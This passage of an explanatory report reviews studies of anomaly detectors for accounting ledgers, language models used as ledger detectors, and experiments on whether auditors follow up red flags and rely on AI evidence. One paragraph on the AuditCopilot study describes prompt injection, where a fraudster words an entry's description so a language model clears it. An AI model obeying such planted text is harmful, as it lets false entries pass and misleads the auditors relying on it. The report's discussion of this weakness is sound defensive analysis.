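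The researchers also decide how common anomalies are, which greatly affects precision. When Gronewald and colleagues altered 0.5, 1.5 and 3 percent of the smallest client ledger, the same nearest-neighbour detector put 14, 40 and 69 planted anomalies, respectively, in its first 100 postings. At the lowest rate, the ledger contained only 17 anomalies. Anomalies are ten times rarer still in the ledger used earlier to explain base rates, which has 50 wrongful entries in 100,000.

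A detector has no single error rate, even on one client's books, because the rate also depends on how unusual the anomalies are. With 3 percent of postings altered in the ledger of 17,505 postings, the same detector's hits in the first 100 fell from 83 for the easiest version of the anomalies to 47 for the hardest.

### Combining rules with models

The garden-tool study tested whether models could shorten the long lists that its four rules produced. It appeared in September 2026, but the work seems to date from 2024. Gronewald and colleagues ran an autoencoder, an isolation forest and HDBSCAN, which groups similar entries and treats those outside any dense group as anomalies. They combined each model with the rules in two ways, either keeping only the entries that both flagged or giving the model the rules' results as extra columns.

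| Method | Anomalies found (of 573) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four rules | 573 | 10,019 | 5% |
| Autoencoder alone | 138 | 373 | 27% |
| Autoencoder, overlap with rules | 138 | 55 | 72% |
| Autoencoder, rule results as columns | 194 | 317 | 38% |
| Isolation forest alone | 554 | 5,546 | 9% |
| Isolation forest, overlap with rules | 554 | 1,214 | 31% |
| Isolation forest, rule results as columns | 573 | 1,881 | 23% |
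| HDBSCAN alone | 50 | 1,319 | 4% |
| HDBSCAN, overlap with rules | 50 | 123 | 29% |
| HDBSCAN, rule results as columns | 105 | 2,125 | 5% |

The isolation forest with rule results as input columns found every planted anomaly and cut false alarms by about four-fifths. That would save a reviewer a lot of time, but it still raised 2,454 flags, more than most audit teams could follow up. Of the 1,881 remaining false alarms, 1,571 had triggered at least one rule, and most of the others were purchases and sales of one item.

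Keeping only the items flagged by both the rules and the model also does well in the table, partly because of how the test was designed. Every planted anomaly was already on a rule list, so the overlap was certain to include every one that the model found. In a real audit, this method would discard everything that only the model flagged, so it would not help an auditor find anomalies that the rules miss.

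The precision column above is calculated from the study's counts and differs sharply from the precision figures in the study. For the isolation forest alone, Gronewald and colleagues report 0.55, while the table has 9 percent. Their figure averages the share of flagged entries that are anomalous and the share of unflagged entries that are ordinary. The second share is almost 100 percent for nearly any detector, because almost all entries are ordinary. An auditor checking the flagged entries would still find that 10 out of 11 were false alarms.

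A less drastic way to combine rules and models is to keep the rule lists and use a model to rank their entries for review. Gronewald and colleagues tried this in the client-ledger study, on a public artificial ledger with 102,429 entries over two years, also for a garden-tool company. The rule for weekends and unusual hours returned 16,493 entries, of which 2.5 percent were anomalous, compared with 23 percent of the 100 that the best unsupervised detector scored highest. For the large cash payment rule, 47 percent of the entries returned were anomalous, compared with 87 percent of the best detector's top 100. However, the researchers knew which entries were anomalous when they identified the best of nine detectors for each rule. An auditor would have to choose a detector without that information, and some of the nine did much worse.

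### Ninety-eight hits of one kind

On the client ledgers, Gronewald and colleagues limited each of the nine unsupervised detectors to a list of 100 postings. The next table shows the best detector on each ledger by number of hits, averaged over five runs, and by fair-share type recall. This second measure is higher when a list includes several types of anomaly. A variational autoencoder is an autoencoder that adds random noise to its compressed layer. Principal component analysis is a simpler method that condenses many columns into a few weighted sums.

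| Postings in ledger | Planted anomalies | Most hits in first 100 | Highest fair-share type recall |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 3,461 | 52 | Nearest neighbour, 40 | Variational autoencoder, 0.65 |
| 5,080 | 76 | Nearest neighbour, 29 | Autoencoder, 0.38 |
| 17,505 | 263 | Nearest neighbour, 42 | Nearest neighbour, 0.31 to 0.32 |
| 279,975 | 4,200 | Principal component analysis and both autoencoders, 98 each | Nearest neighbour, 0.28 to 0.34 |

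The isolation forest, which found 97 percent of the anomalies in the garden-tool study, placed only 3 to 11 anomalies in the first 100 postings here, compared with an average of 1.5 for random ordering. The two results are compatible because the isolation forest flagged 6,100 entries in the garden-tool study, about 12 percent of the ledger, and a list that long can include most of the anomalies even if few of them rank near the top. The two studies also used different anomalies and encoded the entries differently.

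On the largest ledger, three detectors each put about 98 anomalies in the first 100 postings on their lists. On average, at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to an account that appeared nowhere else. The other four types made up 3,864 of the 4,200 planted anomalies but took only two or three of the first 100 places between them. An auditor who read those 100 postings would have found very few extreme amounts, odd payment periods or unusual pairs.

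The auditor could also have found the unknown accounts without a model. Each of the 336 had exactly one posting, and the original ledger used only 24 accounts, so a search for accounts with a single posting would have returned all 336 with at most 24 false alarms.

Fair-share type recall is meant to expose this kind of concentration. Suppose an auditor has time for 100 reviews, and a ledger contains four types with 10, 30, 200 and 400 anomalies. An equal split gives each type 25 reviews. The smallest type can use only 10 of them, which leaves 90 for the other three, or 30 each. The fair shares are therefore 10, 30, 30 and 30. A list earns credit for each type up to its fair share and nothing beyond it:

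$$\text{FSR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\min(f_t,\,c_t)}{c_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of types, $f_t$ is the number of anomalies of type $t$ on the list and $c_t$ is that type's fair share. A list with 100 anomalies of the largest type scores 0.25, because it gets full credit for only one type out of four. A list with 10, 30, 30 and 30 anomalies of the four types scores 1, and one with 10, 15, 75 and 0 scores 0.625. All three lists have a precision of 100 percent.

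On the largest client ledger, each of the five anomaly types has a fair share of 20. The three detectors with 98 hits score at most 0.226. The nearest-neighbour detector found only 34 anomalies, but they covered at least two types, and it scores at least 0.284.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this reversal. First, Gronewald and colleagues kept only the average number of hits per type over five runs for these ledgers, and averages can make a detector look more balanced than it is. If a detector finds 40 extreme amounts in one run and 40 unusual pairs in another, its average is 20 of each. That average earns full credit for both types, although each run earned it for only one. The nearest-neighbour detector's lead might therefore be smaller or absent in a single run. Second, the ranking depends on treating the types as equally important. When the researchers doubled or halved the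 weight of one type at a time, the reversal held in nine of eleven weightings and was uncertain in the other two. An auditor with reason to suspect postings to invented accounts would sensibly prefer the list with 98 hits.

The concentration itself does not depend on these choices, and the encoding largely explains it. Under one-hot encoding, a new account adds a column that only one posting uses, and autoencoders and principal component analysis learn nothing from the rest of the ledger that accounts for it. The researchers encoded contra accounts differently, using columns for only the 20 most common ones and a number for how often each one occurs, presumably because the largest ledger has more than 12,000 of them. A new contra account therefore gets no column, and no detector found these anomalies reliably. The best recall in the first 100 postings was 15 percent on the smallest ledger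 and 5 percent or less on the others. An invented account and an invented contra account are much the same to an auditor, but detection results differed in these tests because the two were encoded differently.

### Anomalies that need two entries to see

The public ledger contains 850 anomalies of eight types. Common rules flag six of these types: high amounts, large cash payments, delayed entries, very delayed entries, postings outside working hours and weekend postings. The other two are postings through a rarely used "shadow" bank account and cross-linked clearings. A clearing entry records that a payment settles an earlier invoice. A cross-linked clearing instead links the payment to an unrelated kind of transaction. For example, a customer's payment for lawnmowers might be recorded as settling the office rent.

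The nearest-neighbour detector had the most hits in the first 1,000 entries, with 215, but the first cross-linked clearing on its list was at entry 4,641. The detector was hardly better than chance at finding this type, since an auditor reading in random order would meet the first of the 20 in the ledger after about 4,900 entries on average.

Two detectors that score each field separately and add up the scores reached all eight types much sooner, one within 1,103 entries and the other within 1,386. Gronewald and colleagues therefore argue for measuring type coverage, the number of types with at least one anomaly among the reviewed entries. Type coverage is a crude measure, however. The detector that needed 1,386 entries had only one cross-linked clearing in its first 1,000, and a random selection of 1,000 entries would have about an 18 percent chance of including at least one. More than 90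 percent of the first 1,000 entries on each detector's list were false alarms.

The researchers trained a supervised model on the true labels and tested it on entries it had not seen in training. Of the 100 entries it ranked as most suspicious, 83 were anomalies, about twice as many as the best unsupervised detector found. Even with labels, however, its top 1,000 included no cross-linked clearings. The model scored each row separately, and a cross-linked clearing looks ordinary on its own because it is anomalous only in relation to the entry it refers to.

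To check this explanation, Gronewald and colleagues compared each clearing entry with the entry it settles and counted how many of three fields (user, text and amount) differed. The 1,000 entries with the most differences included all 20 cross-linked clearings and 92 percent of the anomalous weekend postings. However, they designed this check after seeing where the detectors had failed, and it relies partly on the same person normally recording an invoice and its payment in the artificial company. Many real companies require two different people, so a change of user would be normal there. An amount that differs from the invoice could also be a discount or a part payment. Comparing linked entries is still a sensible audit test, but these results don't show how well it would work at a real client. Gronewald and colleagues could not have run it on the client ledgers, because the exports had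 no links between payments and invoices.

### Learning from a reviewer's decisions

An obvious remedy for a detector whose list is too narrow is to let it learn from the auditor. Gronewald and colleagues tested this with DeepSAD, a neural network that turns each entry into a point and scores it by its distance from a centre. Training pulls most entries towards the centre and pushes away those that a reviewer has judged anomalous, along with entries that resemble them. The test began with an ordinary autoencoder's ranking. A simulated auditor reviewed the top 25 entries, and the network trained on the results and ranked the remaining entries again. This repeated until the auditor had reviewed 100 entries.

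On the public ledger, feedback raised the average number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3. The average number of anomaly types covered, out of eight, rose only from 2.7 to 3.0.

To test whether the labels caused the improvement, the researchers repeated the procedure without them, so the network still retrained between rounds but learned nothing from the reviews. This version found an average of 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 types. The labels therefore accounted for the additional anomalies on average, but not for any increase in the number of types found. The test used only three runs on one ledger, and the starting autoencoder's results varied widely. It found 19, 37 and 64 anomalies in its first 100 entries, in runs that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

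In all three runs, the network concentrated on a type of anomaly that was already on its list. Shadow-account postings made up 60 of 71 hits in one run and 55 of 70 in another, and high amounts made up 58 of 64 in the third. In the run with 55 shadow-account postings, feedback reduced the number of high amounts on the list from 46 to 9. The network found no large cash payments, delayed entries, anomalous weekend postings or cross-linked clearings in any run, although these four types make up more than half of the anomalies in the ledger.

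This is a consequence of selective labels. The model gets better at recognising the anomalies it already ranks highly and never receives an example of the others. Gronewald and colleagues suggest also reviewing some entries that are unlike any reviewed so far, but they have not tested this. Feedback also raised the number of hits on all four client ledgers, from 12 to 29 on the smallest and from 27 to 76 on the largest. The researchers did not keep a record of which types of anomaly those hits were, so it is unknown whether the lists narrowed in the same way.

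The simulated auditor was a program that looked up the true label, so it never made a mistake, as a human auditor might when tired or when given a poor explanation by a clerk. In all the planted-anomaly results in this section, a hit means only that an anomaly reached the list, and no person decided what the flag meant.

With feedback, a real auditor's mistakes would also affect the next list. In this version of DeepSAD, clearing an entry has almost the same effect on training as never reviewing it, so the network learns mainly from entries the auditor marks as anomalous. It would learn almost nothing from an anomaly she wrongly cleared, but if she marked a normal entry as anomalous, similar normal entries would move up the ranking and she would see more of them in the next round.

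### Language models as ledger detectors

Language models can read an entry's description as well as its numbers, and can write a reason for each flag. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on two sets of entries. They gave each model written instructions and an entry's details, without training it on ledgers, and asked for a verdict and a short explanation.

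For one test, Kadir and colleagues drew 5,000 entries from the garden-tool ledger, including 50 planted anomalies. The precision figures here again come from the counts, because they report averages over anomalous and ordinary entries for this test too.

| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
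| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 | 7% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |

The instructions for this test supplied the results of the rules, such as whether somebody had posted the entry late, at a weekend or outside working hours, and told the model to call an entry anomalous only if it had triggered at least two of them. Mistral 8B's low count of 12 false alarms therefore doesn't show that it can identify suspicious entries without those results. A short program could apply the same instruction, but Kadir and colleagues do not report how one would have performed, so there is no way to tell whether any of the models improved on it. The models can't all have followed the instruction correctly, because they flagged different entries. Gronewald and colleagues kept rule results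 out of their own test on the public ledger because most of its anomalies are on rule lists, so the results would have partly revealed which entries were anomalous.

The other test used 5,000 transactions from a real, anonymised ledger. The instructions included summary statistics, a list of warning signs and an isolation forest's result for each transaction. Gemma 7B found 256 of the 329 labelled anomalies, with 32 false alarms. The isolation forest alone found 315, with 719 false alarms. On these figures, an auditor using Gemma 7B would have far fewer flags to read but would miss 73 labelled anomalies instead of 14. The other models were much less precise, and Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,369 false alarms.

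However, nobody knew which transactions in this ledger were wrong. Kadir and colleagues labelled a transaction anomalous if it failed a set of rule-based tests that the client had checked, so the error counts measure disagreement with those rules. If a language model flagged a fraud that the rules had missed, the flag would count as a false alarm, and an auditor who reran the rules would get a perfect score.

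Kadir and colleagues conclude that the isolation forest's result was crucial for precision. Without it, Gemma 7B's false alarms rose from 32 to 1,973, although the exact number is doubtful because the counts for that test add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000. False alarms fell for the other two models in this comparison, from 740 to 543 for Gemma 2B and from 1,369 to 1,232 for Llama. When the researchers also removed the summary statistics, Gemma 7B found only 71 of the 329 labelled transactions. Without those statistics, a model that sees one transaction at a time has little basis for judging whether an amount is unusual for that ledger.

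Most of these models are small enough to run on a firm's own computers, which Kadir and colleagues preferred because accounting data is confidential. The results do not show how larger or newer models would perform.

The study also did not test whether the written explanations help auditors. Kadir and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may not reflect how the model produced its result. They also warn of prompt injection, in which text in the data acts as an instruction to the model. Whoever posts a false entry usually writes its description too, and could word it so that the model clears the entry. A detector that uses only amounts, dates and account codes does not have this weakness.

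## Experiments on whether auditors follow up a flag

In the ledger tests, a detector scored a hit whenever a planted anomaly reached the auditor's list, but a hit only matters in a real audit if the auditor acts on it. Researchers usually use scenario experiments to study whether auditors follow up. They write a case about an imaginary client and include a red flag, a sign that the accounts may be wrong. They then randomly assign auditors to different versions of the case and record what each auditor would do next.

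Two of these experiments, one on false alarms and one on inherited tests, were about audit data analytics, which means any software test that an auditor runs on client data, with or without machine learning. The others were about how supervisors rate and reward scepticism and how well auditors recognise deception, and did not test any such tool.

### More false alarms, less scepticism

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) gave practising auditors red flags from data analytic tools. They varied how often the tool raised false alarms and whether the auditors were consistently rewarded for scepticism. Auditors were less sceptical when false alarms were more common. Consistent rewards made them significantly more sceptical, but not when false alarms were frequent. The abstract doesn't report the size of these effects.

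Barr-Pulliam and colleagues use the term "false positive rate", but they seem to mean the false-alarm share, because they describe the high-rate condition as one in which further investigation is less likely to find a misstatement. The detector in the earlier base-rate example had a false positive rate of only 1 percent, but about 96 percent of its flags were false alarms. An auditor using it would therefore be in a situation like the high-rate condition, despite the detector's low false positive rate.

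Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to produce fewer false alarms. Raising the cut-off is the easiest way to do this. Auditors may then take each flag more seriously, but a higher cut-off also removes some correct flags, so the tool may miss more frauds. A firm can't use the experiment to decide where to set the cut-off, because that depends on how much each extra false alarm reduces follow-up.

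### Charts that somebody else made

Auditors often use tests that a colleague or a central data team designed. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) examined whether this affects how auditors respond to a red flag. They recruited 173 auditors with an average of 4.5 years' experience from four firms in the Netherlands. They adapted their case partly from the study by Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, then a working paper. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published Li, Brazel and colleagues' final version in September 2025, with the same headline percentages as the 2023 draft.

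The fictional client sold sporting goods. Its sales had grown in line with its budget, its industry and its own past, but measures such as its number of customers had fallen sharply. A company that reports more sales while losing customers may be inventing some of the sales. The auditors saw these comparisons in five line charts, one of which showed the mismatch. They estimated what sales should have been, compared this with the recorded figure and decided whether to do more testing. To discourage extra work, the researchers told all the auditors that the audit work on sales was about to exceed its budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

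One group helped develop the charts. These auditors wrote down what data they would use, read that they had already spent 20 hours on the task, and drew one chart that contained no red flag. A second group was told that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third group was told this too and also received Sam's memo on the data, the checks and the hours involved. All three groups then saw the same five charts and supporting data.

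| Group | Auditors | Wanted more testing | Would pursue the red flag with client management or report it to the audit manager | Mentioned the red flag when asked afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helped develop the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inherited the charts | 34 | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% | 46% |

The gap between 54 and 26 percent is large, but the groups are small. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 50 percentage points, so inheriting a test could have a modest or a very large effect.

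With the memo, the share of auditors who wanted more testing rose from 26 to 34 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The share who would pursue or report the red flag rose from 21 to 47 percent, which is much stronger evidence that the memo helped (p < 0.01). In the draft, 54 percent wanted more testing, and 37 percent would have pursued or reported the red flag. NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, combines these measures and describes the 54 percent as auditors who both wanted more work and went to their boss or the client's management.

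Auditors who developed the charts and those who inherited them mentioned the red flag about equally often (last column of the table), so the difference in their actions probably did not come from a difference in what they noticed. However, wanting more testing is an imprecise measure of sceptical action. Of the 35 auditors who helped develop the charts, 19 wanted more testing but only 11 mentioned the red flag afterwards, so at least eight of the 19 may have wanted more testing for some other reason.

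Another 34 auditors received the data without charts. Of these, 53 percent would have pursued or reported the red flag, compared with 21 percent of those who inherited charts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they wanted more testing. Auditors without charts opened the raw data more often than those who had helped develop charts, and spent about 12.6 minutes on the information, compared with 8.9. Charts can therefore save time, but inheriting them may make auditors less likely to act on a red flag.

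Li and colleagues attribute the effect of inheriting the charts to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". People can acquire this feeling by controlling something, putting time and effort into it, or getting to know it closely. An auditor who feels that a test is hers may also feel responsible for dealing with its findings. Auditors who helped develop the charts rated their sense of ownership at 4.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who inherited them.

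The researchers tested this explanation with a mediation analysis. They first estimated how much developing the charts raised ownership, then how much ownership raised the chance that auditors in the same group wanted more testing. They multiplied the two to get the indirect effect, which they estimated at 0.16 on a log-odds scale, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.38. The direct effect, which does not pass through ownership, was 0.55. Ownership seems to account for only about a fifth of the total effect.

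Even that share is uncertain. The researchers assigned auditors to the groups at random, but they could not assign feelings of ownership, and they asked about those feelings after the auditors had decided whether to do more testing. Deciding to do more testing may itself make an auditor feel more ownership.

Ownership is an even weaker explanation for the memo's effect, because the memo did not measurably raise auditors' sense of ownership on average. Li and colleagues then divided the auditors by their scores on an empathy questionnaire. Among those with higher scores, 55 percent with the memo would have pursued or reported the red flag, compared with 11 percent without it. Among the rest, the figures were 38 percent with the memo and 33 percent without. Perhaps empathetic auditors can imagine the work Sam did and come to feel some ownership of it. But the subgroups were small, and a new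 experiment would be needed to confirm the result. A firm could reasonably adopt the memo anyway, since writing one takes little effort.

### Lower ratings for finding nothing

Auditors also have to consider how a supervisor will judge the extra hours spent following up a flag. The outcome effect is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even if it was equally sensible either way. Brazel, Maksymov, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* with 89 audit seniors from two large international firms, all of whom had evaluated junior staff.

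The seniors read about a junior auditor, also called Sam, who noticed an inconsistency in a client's revenue, investigated it and went well over budget. The inconsistency arose because the client had moved some operations overseas. In one version, Sam found that the overseas operation was recording revenue too early. In the other, there was no misstatement. Sam had the same initial evidence and made the same decision to investigate in both versions, so a fair assessment of Sam's scepticism would also be the same.

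On a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant that Sam had met expectations, the seniors rated Sam 3.26 on average when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam did not. The averages were almost the same in the original 2016 experiment with 96 seniors, at 3.18 and 1.69. The effect is large, at nearly one standard deviation of the ratings.

Brazel and colleagues call the lower rating a penalty, but it was still well above "met expectations", so the seniors did not think that Sam had performed badly. Even a small difference in ratings could harm Sam's career, though, because audit firms commonly rank staff against others at the same level and use the ranking to decide raises, bonuses and promotions.

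The researchers tried to reduce the effect by adding an explanation of the inconsistency and the additional work to the budget file, so that a senior looking at the overspend would also see the reason for it. The explanation made almost no difference to the ratings. When Sam found nothing, it made seniors more likely to regard the extra hours as a normal cost of the audit, but this didn't lead to a better evaluation. The 2016 experiment had also tested having Sam consult the supervisor beforehand, which was largely ineffective, and describing strong support from the client's audit committee, which did not help.

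These failures suggest that a lack of information isn't the problem. The seniors could see why Sam had investigated, but they still gave more credit when the investigation found a misstatement. A detector with many false alarms would make this worse. If 4 percent of flags are correct, an auditor who conscientiously follows up 25 of them will, on average, have to justify 24 investigations of false alarms for every one that concerns a real misstatement.

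### When a reward backfires

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2022), in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, tested whether rewarding auditors for justified scepticism, even when they find nothing, encourages more of it. They found that a reward could reduce scepticism on the next task.

Their first experiment involved 112 audit seniors. Each read that this was the first year on the client's audit and that they had already investigated a doubt that turned out to be unfounded. Half received a positive evaluation for that work and half a middling one. All the seniors then examined the client's sales. As in the inherited-test study, sales had grown while measures such as the number of customers had fallen. The researchers made the fall minor, moderate or severe, and asked them whether the sales account needed further investigation.

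Seniors who had received the reward were less likely to act. They recognised that a severe red flag was more inconsistent with the client's figures than a minor one, but were no more inclined to investigate it. They were also less willing to tell their manager about a severe red flag. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that the reward surprised them and they did not expect another, so they preferred not to risk a good evaluation on a second investigation that would probably find nothing.

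NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, the university's account of the published paper, describes two further experiments. The second compared 36 professional auditors with 52 graduate accounting students. The auditors again became less likely to act after a reward, while the students became more likely. Brazel takes this as evidence that auditors learn their caution at work. That is plausible, but the groups were not randomly assigned and may have differed in other ways.

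In the third experiment, 71 accounting students worked on the same kind of case, and half of them learned that their supervisor consistently supported scepticism even when it found nothing. This made them more likely to identify and investigate red flags. The result fits Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' finding that consistent rewards can work for practising auditors. Consistent rewards change what an auditor expects after the next false alarm, while a single reward may look like luck. But a student may believe a few sentences about a supportive supervisor more readily than would an auditor who has spent four years working under tight budgets.

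Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also surveyed 127 audit supervisors about who gives such rewards. Supervisors rated fruitless but justified scepticism more highly if they thought their own superiors would reward them for it, and if they had more experience with teams whose members consulted one another. These are correlations, but they suggest that a firm may have to change how partners evaluate managers before managers will evaluate juniors differently.

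Training auditors to be more alert may not be enough either. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research that divides scepticism into noticing a problem, which requires taking risks seriously, and acting on it, which requires overcoming personal risks. The researchers warn that encouraging vigilance "may also make the path from judgment to action more difficult". An auditor who readily imagines what could go wrong with the accounts may just as readily imagine the personal consequences of speaking up, such as an angry client.

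### Is it rational to ignore a detector that is mostly wrong?

So far, these experiments treat less follow-up as a failure. But auditors have limited time, and it can be reasonable to spend less of it on a detector whose flags are rarely correct. Suppose following up one flag costs $c$, a fraction $p$ of flags are correct, the auditor recognises a wrongful entry with probability $d$, and missing it causes a loss of $L$. Following up is worthwhile on average if:

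$$p \times d \times L > c$$

If the chance of success, $p$, falls and nothing else changes, an auditor should be less willing to investigate. The lower scepticism that Barr-Pulliam and colleagues observed may therefore be reasonable. Showing that it was a mistake would require evidence that auditors cut their follow-up by more than the fall in $p$ justified.

In the earlier ledger with 50 wrongful entries, the detector flagged 1,045 entries, 45 of them wrongful, and the reviewer recognised half of the wrongful ones. If each follow-up takes three hours at €100 an hour, following up the whole list costs €313,500 and finds 22 or 23 frauds, or about €14,000 per fraud found. That would be worth spending to find frauds the size of Keller's €480,000 sale, but not ones the size of the €1,800 vehicle entry.

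If only one of the 1,045 flags is correct, however, the case for ignoring them is much stronger. The auditor would spend the same €313,500 for a 50 percent chance of finding that fraud. This is worthwhile only if missing it would cost more than €627,000, so even Keller's sale would not justify the work unless the harm went well beyond the amount of the entry. The harm might be that large, since investors and lenders could make much larger decisions based on the false figure.

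The argument for ignoring a noisy detector is much weaker when the auditor can run a quick check before committing to a three-hour investigation. Suppose a ten-minute request for a delivery record clears nine-tenths of the innocent flags without clearing the fraudulent one. Only about 105 flags then need the full three hours. The total cost falls to about €49,000, and the search becomes worthwhile if missing the one fraud would cost more than about €98,000. A forged delivery record could clear the fraudulent flag, though, so the auditor should choose a first check that a fraudster can't easily anticipate.

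These sums include the losses to everyone who relies on the accounts, but an individual auditor has different stakes. With 4 percent precision and a 50 percent chance of recognising a fraud, a follow-up has about a 2 percent chance of finding something. Otherwise, the auditor has used up the budget and can expect the lower rating that Sam received. Ignoring the flag can therefore be rational for the auditor even when it is a bad decision for investors. Better detectors reduce this conflict by raising $p$, and consistent rewards reduce it by penalising auditors less for an unsuccessful search.

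There is also some evidence that auditors avoid false alarms even when fraud is common. In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) gave 31 people with an average of 24 years' experience in auditing or fraud work excerpts from chief executives' answers to financial analysts, and collected 124 judgements on whether the results under discussion were fraudulent. The excerpts came from ten companies, five of which had later restated their accounts in connection with fraud, an official investigation or a class-action lawsuit. The researchers told participants how common fraud was among the companies, so they had no reason to assume that almost all were honest.

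Even so, the participants were right more than half the time about honest companies but not about fraudulent ones. Other participants, who first read that deceivers often experience negative emotions, were right more than half the time about both. Hobson and colleagues argue that experienced auditors learn to explain away signs of fraud because a false accusation immediately harms the auditor who makes it. They cite evidence that auditors who expose fraud at their own client lose the client about half the time. Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois news bureau that auditing students who read the same statement still did no better than chance.

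If this interpretation is right, auditors may remain just as reluctant to raise an alarm when their firm introduces a more precise detector. The improvement after a single instruction suggests that participants already had some of the ability they seemed to lack. But the experiment was small, involved no detector and measured judgements about fraud, not decisions to investigate. Many people also find deception hard to recognise, whatever their incentives.

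### From the scenario to the audit

Researchers can isolate one cause in a scenario by holding everything else constant, but this also removes much of what makes scepticism difficult. Participants only recorded what they intended to do and faced no consequences for it. They did not have to question a finance director they had been friendly with for years, or ask a partner for another week. They also knew that researchers had written the case, which may have made them look harder for a hidden problem. The absolute percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what auditors do at work. The differences between groups are more useful, although their size could change under real pressure.

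In the experiment on inherited charts, auditors who "developed" the charts spent only a few minutes doing so and read about the other 20 hours. Real developers might feel much more ownership, so this difference from practice may also have weakened the effect. Real developers might also become attached to a bad test and defend it when it misses something. The experiment could not detect this because its red flag was genuine and it included no faulty test.

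The case also had no version without the red flag. An auditor who always asked for more testing would have appeared highly sceptical, but would strain a real audit's budget. The reward experiment partly addresses this by varying the severity of the red flag, because a good auditor should respond more to a severe one. To measure the quality of follow-up fully, researchers would need to give auditors a mixture of innocent and fraudulent entries and let them gather evidence on each. They could then count the frauds that auditors pursued and the hours they wasted on innocent entries.

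Such an experiment would also need a realistic queue of flags. Participants in the inherited-test and reward studies each considered one client's sales account, whereas a detector may produce hundreds of flags. An auditor might investigate the first ten thoroughly and only glance at the next ninety, a decline that can't be seen in a single decision made in a training session. Records from firms and banks are a better source on how people cope with those volumes.

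None of these studies isolated the effect of machine learning. Li and colleagues used line charts, and the reward experiments used a comparison of sales with other figures. The outcome-effect study described a junior's investigation without testing any tool. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues studied data analytic tools in general and did not compare machine learning with simpler methods.

Li and colleagues have good reason to expect their findings to extend to artificial intelligence. Practitioners told them that a central team often runs the first tests on a full population of transactions, then passes the anomalies to the auditors on the engagement. Few of those auditors will have helped to build the model, so a low sense of ownership could be normal. However, Li and colleagues also suggest that artificial intelligence could encourage scepticism by screening out false alarms.

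A model's flag also gives the auditor less information than the charts did. The charts showed sales rising while customer numbers fell, a conflict the auditor could immediately ask management about. With an anomaly score of 0.72, somebody has to examine the entry first to find out what to ask. Auditors may also react differently to a result because it comes from AI rather than a human specialist, which a separate group of experiments tests.

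## Experiments on how much weight reviewers give to AI output

Reviewers show algorithm aversion when they give an AI system's advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. They show automation bias when they give automated output more weight than it deserves, which includes overlooking problems because the system did not flag them. Experiments with auditors have mostly found aversion, while much of the evidence on automation bias comes from other occupations.

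### The same evidence from a person and from a machine

A bank must estimate how much of its lending it will never recover. It deducts this amount, the allowance for loan losses, from the value of its loans, so an allowance that is too small overstates its profit. Auditors often check such estimates against evidence from their own firm's valuation specialists, and some firms are developing AI systems to do the specialists' work.

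Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested whether auditors treat evidence from an AI system the same way as evidence from human specialists. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which 170 audit seniors received the same evidence that a bank client's allowance was too low. Some read that it came from the firm's in-house valuation group, others that it came from the firm's own AI system, and both sources' accuracy and reliability were described in identical words. The seniors then proposed an adjustment to management's figure.

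The researchers also varied how management had produced that figure. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts valued the loans' collateral using their judgment and a variety of methods. In the other, the bank updated the collateral values uniformly from detailed market data.

Auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the contradictory evidence came from the AI system, particularly when management's inputs were relatively objective. In the earlier version, the source of the evidence mattered only when management had used the more structured process.

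Distrusting a machine may sound like scepticism, but here it had the opposite effect, because the auditors were choosing between the firm's evidence and management's. If $M$ is management's allowance, $F$ is the figure that the firm's evidence supports and $w$ is the weight the auditor gives to that evidence, then:

$$\text{proposed adjustment} = w \times (F - M)$$

Suppose management's allowance is €40 million, the firm's evidence supports €60 million, and any misstatement above €10 million is material. An auditor who gives a human specialist a weight of 0.6 proposes an adjustment of €12 million, which leaves a gap of €8 million. If she gives the AI system a weight of 0.4, she proposes €8 million and leaves a gap of €12 million, so she accepts a material misstatement if the firm's evidence is right. These weights are invented, but the direction matches the experiment. The client had also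 selected the market data, which made management's objective-looking process less reassuring than it seemed.

The case had no correct allowance, so the experiment can't show whether auditors trusted the AI system too little or the human specialist too much. There is some evidence for both. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers evidence that an insurance client's reserve for claims was $28 million too low, a material amount. The accompanying memo described the specialist's methods and assumptions either briefly or in detail.

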